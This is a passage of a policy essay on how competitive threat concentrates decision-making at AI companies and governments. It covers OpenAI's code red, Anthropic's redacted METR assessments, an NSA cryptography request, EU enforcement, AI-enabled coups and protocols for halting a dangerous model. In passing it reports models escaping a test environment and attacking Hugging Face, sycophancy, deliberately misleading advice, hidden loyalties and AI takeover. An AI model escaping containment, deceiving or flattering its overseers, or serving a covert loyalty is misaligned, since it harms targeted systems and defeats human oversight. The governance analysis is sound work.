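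OpenAI then declared its own code red. In a December 2025 memo, chief executive Sam Altman called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and told staff to delay work on advertising and autonomous agents, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). According to a Wall Street Journal report reproduced in Low's *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (2025), Altman wanted an eight-week pause for side projects such as the video generator Sora. He also told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", meaning data on which responses users preferred.

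OpenAI had relied on this method before. The method had made an earlier model, GPT-4o, very popular but also sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with and flatter users. Some staff had warned that overusing the signals could make a model unsafe. Altman now thought the company had dealt with the worst of the problem. His memo also defined success narrowly, as reaching the top of a leaderboard on which users vote for the better of two answers. The threat-rigidity hypothesis predicts this combination of a familiar method, a narrow target and instructions from the top.

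Executives also overruled employees who wanted more time to improve the next model, GPT-5.2. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because OpenAI had done something similar before the code red. By its own account, it launched an update to GPT-4o even though some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. User tests had been positive, and the company later described the decision as "the wrong call".

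Other details suggest a deliberate choice of priorities. In *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* (2025), Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford quote Fidji Simo, then head of applications, describing a code red as a way to decide what can wait. She said GPT-5.2 had been in the works for months and that its release date was not directly related to the alert. An employee who worked on ChatGPT described the mood as focused but not panicked. OpenAI had already declared code reds over the Chinese developer DeepSeek and over Anthropic's Claude, so by December 2025 the code red was a well-learned response.

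OpenAI was not close to failing, since ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users. March and Shapira's model would therefore predict that its leaders would focus on their target and take more risks to reach it. Delaying new products to protect ChatGPT postponed revenue that OpenAI was counting on to break even by 2030, so the decision carried risk even though it looks cautious.

The strongest evidence that OpenAI tested fewer alternatives comes from The Irish Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), a Financial Times report that draws on ten current and former employees. Researchers have to ask top executives for computing power. People close to the company said that researchers who did not work on language models often got none, or too little to test their ideas. One former employee said the race required "trying to do what you know best and expect that to be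 working".

Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, wanted to study how a model could keep learning from new data without forgetting what it knew. Leaders rejected his requests for staff and computing power. He and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, could not settle their disagreement, and Tworek left in January 2026. According to people who knew about the dispute, Pachocki objected to the particular method Tworek had in mind and saw more promise in OpenAI's existing designs. A chief scientist's job includes rejecting projects for that reason, whether or not the company is under threat.

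Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected the employees' account, saying that foundational research still received most of the company's computing power and included hundreds of projects proposed by staff rather than management. Both accounts could be true. Suppose a company has 40 exploratory projects, and each one's share of computing power falls from 0.5% to 0.2%. If a fair test takes 0.4%, the company still has 40 projects but can't properly test any of them unless it drops some. A researcher would therefore need to know how much computing power each project received before and after Gemini 3, not just how many projects there were.

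Concern about its own model had led OpenAI to seek more information rather than restrict it. In the spring of 2025, it declared a "code orange" over GPT-4o's sycophancy, spent more on understanding the problem, and consulted mental health experts.

### Reorganizations in 2026

Control at OpenAI became more concentrated in the summer of 2026, partly because senior executives left. Altman's top deputy, the chief operating officer and the chief revenue officer all left within a month, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). Co-founder Greg Brockman became more involved at every level to try to overtake Anthropic among business customers. Citing The Verge, Parekh's *OpenAI Consolidates under Brockman, pre-IPO* (2026) describes him as running the company day to day while Altman remains chief executive. This matches Hermann's contraction of authority, in which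 fewer people exercise the same powers. Competition was one motive, but OpenAI was also preparing to go public, and many companies replace executives before doing so.

Changes to safety teams have more effect on what leaders hear. In July, Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* that one executive would take charge of both research and safety. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the company moved the team's seven employees elsewhere. The team's job had been to promote OpenAI's stated mission of making advanced AI benefit everyone.

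If researchers and safety staff report to different executives, their disagreements may reach the chief executive. If they share one boss, that person can settle a dispute, and the chief executive may never learn about it. But safety staff who work alongside researchers may find problems sooner. To tell which effect is larger, one could compare how often safety concerns delayed or changed releases before and after the two groups were merged.

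Having fewer teams does not always mean having fewer ideas. In November, OpenAI broke up its separate robotics team. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*, attributes this to new thinking about how to build general-purpose robots, at a time when the company's general models were starting to run them. A Chinese report, 钟 (2026), in *OpenAI组织调整，解散机器人团队*, adds that the robotics researchers now report to Mark Chen, while the applied and hardware groups report to Brockman. OpenAI said robotics remained central to its plans, and it was still advertising 15 robotics jobs. It had closed an earlier robotics team in 2020, when data were scarce, and started again in 2024, so dropping a line of research need not be permanent.

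### Secrecy towards outsiders and towards staff

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, let outsiders study how much AI was speeding up its research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at about twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks.

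METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so the public saw little of the reasoning. Anthropic's reason was that confidential details "could accelerate other AI developers". METR's agreement with Anthropic let it disclose that the redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them.

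The redactions are poor evidence of threat-rigidity. The hypothesis concerns the information that decision-makers take in, and the redactions withheld nothing from Anthropic's leaders, who gained a critic with access to extensive internal data. Protecting trade secrets from rivals is also an ordinary precaution, and Anthropic was already taking it a year earlier, when it likewise supplied both redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). To show that competition increased the secrecy, a researcher would have to compare how much Anthropic removed from similar reports over time.

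Trade secrets explain one omission less well. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. Publishing that caveat would hardly have helped a rival build a better model, and in November METR published its own estimate of about two. Still, Anthropic had thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the public version omitted the uncertainty but did not contradict the private one.

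The omission mattered because Anthropic uses a threshold for research acceleration as an early warning. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

Redaction also keeps other critics from checking a company's reasoning. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey was too small and its questions too coarse. Other experts might find similar weaknesses in the November evidence if they could see it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them in exchange for the assessment. He also suggests that Congress demand the full version.

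Secrecy towards a company's own staff is closer to what the hypothesis predicts. In the Apollo Research report *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argue that a company in a winner-takes-all race may deploy its best models only internally, both to speed up its own research and to deny rivals the benefit. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, but that delay alone is not a sign of rigidity, since a company may also hold a model back to test it.

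Stix and colleagues describe three levels of access to a model inside a company: the whole company, selected teams, or a few people such as the leadership. Narrow access reduces some risks but leaves a few people with most of the information and little oversight. It may also make faults harder to find, because developers often discover what a model can do by using it.

Suppose each user has a 1% chance of noticing a particular fault in a month, and a 0.1% chance of leaking something important. With 500 users, the chance that at least one notices the fault is 99%, and the chance of a leak is 39%. With 20 users, the figures are 18% and 2%. On these invented numbers, a company that fears a leak has a good reason to restrict access, but it will probably miss the fault if it does. Trained testers would improve the odds, since 20 people with a 20% chance each would almost certainly find it.

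Stix and colleagues recommend access according to need, a board to oversee internal deployment, and a team to monitor it. They also want companies to share critical information with cleared staff and government agencies. These measures would let companies keep secrets from rivals without leaving every judgement to the leadership. Current law does little to require them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that most obligations begin only when a company releases a system to outsiders.

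### After the security incidents

Two incidents in October 2026 gave AI companies new reason to fear leaks. On 9 October, authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The engineer pleaded not guilty. TechSpot reported that OpenAI saw no sign of access to its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours, reaching salary records and internal messages. According to eSecurity Planet, Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion but said Cathedral had overstated the risk.

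Tighter security after a leak can be a sensible precaution if it addresses how the information got out. For example, Anthropic could restrict third-party software, and OpenAI could search its meeting rooms. If either company instead stopped research teams from seeing one another's results, or moved unrelated spending decisions to top executives, threat-rigidity would be a better explanation.

The public record shows little about who lost access inside either company afterwards. OpenAI reorganized its robotics work a month after the arrest, but it gave a technical reason and nothing connects the two events. Anthropic went ahead with METR's assessment, which appeared on 5 November. The intrusion may have led the company to redact more, although it cited competition as the reason. Companies are also more likely to announce inviting an evaluator than shutting out some of their researchers.

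Anthropic's share structure was probably not another reaction to the October reports, since bankers were already pitching the share sale in August. Fortune reported that the company's 26 October filing to sell shares gave a company held by the seven co-founders 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except the election of a board majority, which belongs to a separate trust. The structure keeps new shareholders from outvoting the founders, but it is not evidence that decisions about models have moved from researchers to executives.

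OpenAI faced a different threat that summer, when its own models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team weeks later and divided the work among existing teams. OpenAI denies disbanding the team. If the report is right, OpenAI broke up a group of specialists just after an incident in their field. But METR, an outside organization, also carried out a brief independent investigation of how the AI agents had behaved.

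### Openness towards rivals

On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, although one would expect threatened companies to share less with competitors. The limits would rise as companies showed that they had adequate safeguards. The Next Web reported that OpenAI suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text.

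Anthropic answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, published the company's figures on that measure and offered to collaborate. He also argued that perplexity is easy to game and misses much of what makes a model capable.

Anthropic's publication of figures is evidence against a general retreat into secrecy, because it gives rivals information they did not have. OpenAI's proposal is weaker evidence, since making a proposal requires little sacrifice and a limit could also protect companies that are already ahead. Anthropic had withheld research data a month earlier, so it seems to choose what to share according to how much it would help a competitor, whereas a company acting out of fear might be less selective.

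Leaders also show some sign of responding to outside criticism. Five days after METR published its review, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for accelerated research. It said it based this on the models it expected to build, not on what it had observed in current ones, so the review may not have changed the company's mind. But a company that was shutting out unwelcome information would probably have disputed the review.

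### What AI assistants might change

Executives may soon get much of their information from AI. Stix and colleagues quote Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella: "I think with AI and work with my colleagues." An assistant could widen a leader's view by reading every team's reports, including those nobody has time to pass up the hierarchy. That would ease the information overload that, according to Hermann and to Smart and Vertinsky, causes much of the restriction of information in a crisis.

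An AI assistant might also concentrate control. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a busy boss leaves real authority to her subordinates because she knows too little to overrule them. An assistant could inform her well enough to take that authority back. But if it made her feel well informed when she wasn't, she would overrule people who know more than she does.

Sycophancy makes the second outcome more likely. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* warns that a sycophantic model may repeat a user's mistaken beliefs. An executive who asks how to beat a rival's new model has already assumed that beating it is the right goal, and an AI assistant may suggest ways to do so without questioning that goal. Asking several copies of the same assistant probably won't help much, because they share the same training and tend to miss the same things. A misaligned model, whose goals differ from what its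 developers intended, could even give misleading advice on purpose.

This is inference, since the evidence on sycophancy comes from ordinary users, not executives under threat. A company could test it by giving managers a plan with a hidden flaw and having some tell the assistant that they favour the plan. If the assistant mentions the flaw less often to those managers, it is repeating their assumptions. Human advisers should take the same test, because subordinates also tend to defer under stress.

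An assistant can report only what somebody has written down or told it. Before the GPT-4o update, the testers had only a feeling that something was slightly off, while the user tests produced clear numbers. A summary of the written evidence would probably have supported the launch.

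## Governments in a fast AI transition

When COVID-19 arrived, governments already employed epidemiologists and had laws for epidemics. They would have less relevant expertise and fewer relevant laws in a fast AI transition, in which AI advances so quickly that institutions have months rather than decades to respond. A few private companies hold most of the knowledge about the newest models, and some choices may be hard to reverse.

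### What would be different

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI capable of doing research could compress a century of technological progress into a decade or less. Governments would have to make consequential decisions in quick succession about new weapons, AI-enabled autocracy and the moral status of digital minds, while their procedures stayed as slow as before. The European Union's AI Act, for example, took effect in August 2024, but the European Commission could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until August 2026. At ten times the usual pace, those two years would bring 20 years of new technology. This scenario depends on AI research speeding up as much as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect.

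Some official warnings already assume such a timescale. A joint statement on AI-powered cyberattacks, reported in NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*, said, "The timeline is not years, it is months." More than 100 companies gave a similar warning in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

Months are a long time in crisis research. The violence at Heizel Stadium, for example, escalated over 25 minutes. A president can decide in a day, but a legislature may need a year to pass a law, so a fast transition would be much more urgent for the legislature. Power could therefore move to the executive even if nobody felt threatened.

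Because private companies own the information, the centre would depend on people with a stake in its decision. In a flood, the people who know most are public officials such as mayors and police officers, whereas with AI they are employees of companies that may lose billions from a delay. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

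Governments have reason to act early because they can't recall an AI model once thousands of people have copied it. They also have reason to be careful about granting emergency powers, since the people who receive them may not give them back.

### Four predictions

Research on governments in crisis suggests four answers to the question of who would decide whether to stop a dangerous model:

| Prediction | Who decides | Why it might happen |
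|---|---|---|
| Small executive circle | The head of government and a few officials | The law is slow and the information is secret |
| Rivalry between agencies | Several agencies, by bargaining | AI affects defence, trade, science and policing, and each agency wants a role |
| Delegation to companies | Executives and boards | Companies have the expertise, and politicians can avoid blame |
| No decision | Nobody, so the model stays in use | The danger is uncertain and stopping is costly |

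In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, a committee of company leaders and government officials oversees a fictional American AI developer. The committee must decide whether to keep using a model that may be deceiving its makers, while the evidence is inconclusive and a Chinese rival is close behind. Humanity loses control in the ending where the committee carries on, while a few people stay in charge in the ending where it slows down. The scenario illustrates how an oversight body could depend on the company it oversees, but it is fiction and does not show that governments would set up such a committee.

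### Who decides in Washington

Congress's inaction on AI fits the prediction that no decision would be made. In September 2026, *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (ABC News, 2026) described political inaction in Washington despite urgent warnings from the industry. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that there were still no new laws by early December.

The White House at first delegated oversight of AI development to the companies themselves. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology executives signed a voluntary accord. The companies promised internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Trump praised their "tremendous self-policing" and called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The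 accord acknowledges that laws may make sense later.

Delegating to companies has at least two weaknesses. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry regulate itself and notes that Anthropic, whose chief executive Dario Amodei had called for a slowdown, was winning the race at the time. It may also be illegal for companies to slow down together. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes an antitrust suit claiming that the four companies coordinated a slowdown that could harm paying subscribers. If such claims succeed, a slowdown may need the government's authority even if every company wants one.

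In October, Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The group's stated job is to coordinate federal policy and consult the public and industry, so it may decide very little, even though it looks like a small executive circle.

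*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) provides stronger evidence of central control. It reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks and protects codes for the US government, examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. If this is right, the government had centralized some decisions without passing a law, and VandeHei and Allen were mistaken when they wrote four days earlier that there was "no real enforcement". A study that counted only statutes would also have missed this centralization.

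#### The cryptography request

The NSA's dealings with OpenAI and Anthropic are the most detailed test so far. Since the summer, these companies and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the government that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. VandeHei reports that they had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

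On 3 December the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research and limit any further work to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency. Faisal (2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*) adds that the request came weeks before the public warnings. VandeHei also reports a request to pause, but it is unclear whether every company complied. The NSA has since disputed the reports, according to Barrett (2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

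In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, two companies said they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when". They restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods and tightened security around their most capable models, but the statement does not mention a pause. They described the weaknesses as no immediate threat. The flaws do not affect the new "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics and should also withstand quantum computers.

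If the Times is right, the request is a clear case of constriction of control, because fewer people would do the research and the NSA would have more influence over it. It is weaker evidence for threat-rigidity, because secrecy is an ordinary precaution with a discovery that criminals could use, and because the NSA was also gaining information from the companies. The evidence would be stronger if officials stopped consulting outside cryptographers or sought control over unrelated research.

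The events of that week offer only slight evidence of rivalry between agencies. On 2 December, three federal bodies, including the NSA, found no immediate and widespread threat. The same day, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), the NSA alone warned of "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that conflicting warnings rattled markets, and that officials and companies then coordinated their statements. But the NSA signed both notices, and a threat can be significant without being immediate, so bad drafting could explain the difference as well as rivalry could.

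#### Whether a pause would help

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing research. Her 2026 article, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argues that cryptography has become strong through open attempts to break it. It also argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories, and that adversaries can carry on if American researchers stop. She discloses in the article that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

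The best reply is that adversaries may find it easier to steal an attack than to discover one. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China could steal the companies' work. Suppose replacing the vulnerable systems takes a year, during which an adversary has a 10% chance of finding the attack alone and a 20% chance of stealing it if an American company develops it. Pausing the research for that year would cut the adversary's chance of getting the attack from 28% to 10%. But if the adversary has an 80% chance of finding it alone, a pause would cut the total only from 84% to 80%.

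A pause also has a drawback if defenders still have something to learn. They already know that they should replace the older systems, so a finished attack on those systems might not tell them much more. But research on the replacements could reveal practical flaws that are important to find before everyone switches. On 30 November Anthropic published a new quantum attack on some of the mathematics used in post-quantum encryption. The attack would take astronomical computing resources, but it led cryptographers to set up an emergency review group, which brings more people into the problem. It would therefore be reasonable to restrict work on finished attacks against old systems while continuing to test new ones, rather than pause both.

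### Europe and China

The European Union decided who would be in charge before it faced an emergency. Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million. These powers formally centralize authority at the European level, but they come from a planned law, so the change resembles the bureaucratic response to low time pressure more than a sudden seizure of control.

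The Commission's real authority is more doubtful. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*), and by November it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Commission is therefore actively seeking information from companies, but it may still lack the expertise to judge what they send. Other parts of the law depend on national authorities. By March, only 8 of the 27 member states had notified the Commission of the contact point they were supposed to set up by August 2025.

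The Commission also wants international rules. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that the EU backs a plan by Finland, Norway and 20 other countries for a body to monitor AI safety, despite American resistance. Europe can keep a model off its own market, but it would need international cooperation to influence how an American company uses the model internally.

China has also centralized some decisions about which technologies leave the country. In 2020 it added several kinds of AI, including personalized recommendation, to its catalogue of restricted exports. Companies need a government licence to export restricted technologies, so the change gave the state a say in whether ByteDance could sell TikTok's recommendation algorithm to an American buyer.

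Export rules move some decisions from companies to the government, but we can learn little from them about who would stop a dangerous model inside China. They are also a poor test of whether threat centralizes authority, because the Chinese state already had extensive control over its technology companies.

### A single national project

If several companies are racing and none can stop without falling behind, one solution is to put the work under a single authority. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would start some kind of national AI project by 2027 or 2028. The government could work with the companies as it does with defence contractors, without owning them.

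Aschenbrenner argues that no start-up can protect its models from a determined foreign intelligence service. He also thinks a national project could use part of its lead over China to work on safety, whereas a company that pauses may fall behind another American company. If AI confers enormous power, he would rather see it held by an elected government with courts and a constitution than by a chief executive.

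In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Forethought, a research organization that studies rapid AI progress, guessed that combining Western AGI projects into one would be bad, mainly because it would concentrate power, though it found the overall effect very uncertain. A merger would end the race between American companies but might intensify the one with China. A single project would have fewer places to attack and probably better protection, but foreign governments would try harder to steal from it.

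Aschenbrenner's best reply on power is that refusing to centralize may not keep power dispersed. If one company pulls far ahead, the choice may be between its executives and the government. That is a good argument for government oversight of the leader, but a weak one for abolishing its competitors, who could still provide a check and confirm findings. Two companies found the weaknesses in cryptography separately, which gave the government more reason to believe them. A single project could run two independent teams, but its leaders could merge them if money ran short.

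A government could also impose common limits while leaving the companies separate, as Amodei (2026) proposes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists five principles, including outside testing, evaluators with employee-like access, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. VandeHei and Allen describe the speed limit as a 60- to 90-day wait before a new model can help develop the next one. Amodei would also let the government block training or releases.

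David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls the plan "regulatory capture" because only large companies can afford its fixed costs. Exempting small developers would answer much of this objection, but safety advocates think some small models are dangerous too, especially those that people can download and alter. A rule based on what a model can do would fit the problem better than one based on its developer's size, although applying it would require testing small models.

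### Ruling without anyone's help

In earlier crises, central power was limited mostly because leaders needed local officials to tell them what was happening and carry out their orders. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove this dependence. Even a dictator now relies on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI systems could do their work, a small group might seize and hold power without them. The paper's summary, also titled *AI-enabled coups*, names heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects as the most likely to attempt a coup, even in established democracies.

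"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three ways AI could help a small group seize power. A leader could make an AI workforce loyal to himself instead of to the law. Somebody could build secret loyalties into a model that is later used throughout the government and army. Or a few people could have exclusive access to systems that surpass human experts at strategy, weapons development and hacking. A single national project would increase this last risk unless several institutions shared access to its models.

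AI could weaken the usual case against centralization, which is that leaders who take too many decisions run out of time and lose touch with the field. AI could read every report and supervise every order, so evidence that overloaded centres failed in the past may have little bearing on a centre with millions of AI workers.

One objection is that this requires AI to be both extremely capable and widely installed in armed forces, which usually adopt technology slowly. Other countries, companies and branches of government could also use their own AI to resist. Davidson and colleagues' concern is strongest if one project gets far ahead, so the objection supports keeping capabilities spread out rather than ignoring the problem.

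The plotters would also have to trust their AI. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* points out that people who used AI to seize power could not easily use other humans to control it, which would give a misaligned system an opportunity to take over. This risk might deter a cautious leader, but leaders who feel threatened tend to consult fewer people, and the advisers who remain may be the least likely to warn them of it.

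Governments could reduce the risk by requiring AI systems to obey the law regardless of who gives the order, inspecting them for hidden loyalties, and giving courts and legislatures access to systems as capable as the executive's. These protections would have to be in place before a crisis, because a leader who has just received emergency powers has little reason to add them.

### Halting a deployment

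Suppose a model that thousands of businesses use begins breaking into other companies' computers. Deciding whether to halt it involves several decisions, and the conditions under which centralization helps point to different people for each:

| Decision | Who should make it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a reason to halt | The government, in advance | Each company would prefer a lenient rule for itself |
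| Whether something looks wrong | The company's staff, outside evaluators and customers | They see the model's behaviour first |
| Whether to stop it for a few days | Designated staff or evaluators at the company | Waiting may be dangerous, and they can reverse the halt |
| Whether rival models must stop too | The government | No company wants to stop alone |
| How to repair the model | The company | It knows the system best |
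| Whether to restart it | The government, using independent tests | The company has a strong interest in restarting |

Whether a company's staff should stop a model without waiting for a government decision depends on the costs and on how many alarms are real. Suppose stopping the model costs $20 million a day, a dangerous model does $2 billion of damage a day, and 5% of alarms are real. Waiting three days for a government decision would cause $300 million in expected damage, while a three-day halt would cost $60 million, so staff should stop the model before asking. If fewer than 1% of alarms were real, leaving the model running while officials investigated would cost less.

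Giving many people the power to halt a model would cause more mistaken halts. If each of ten people had a 2% chance of stopping the model by mistake in a given month, there would be an 18% chance of at least one mistaken halt that month. A government could limit the damage by making each halt expire after three days unless the government confirmed it.

The government would then need people who could judge the evidence within three days. Evaluators already working inside the company could report to the government directly, so officials would not have to rely on executives who want to restart the model. A 36-person office might manage one such case, but it would struggle if five companies halted their models in the same week. Officials could decide beforehand which cases come first, and arrange to borrow experts from universities and from companies with no stake in the result.

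Some users may also need an exception. A hospital that relies on the model to schedule operations could be in more danger from a sudden halt than from the fault. The hospital knows its own danger better than the government does, but it has no reason to consider the harm to others. Officials could set the maximum risk for any exception in advance and let hospitals apply that limit, provided the model runs on a system cut off from the internet.
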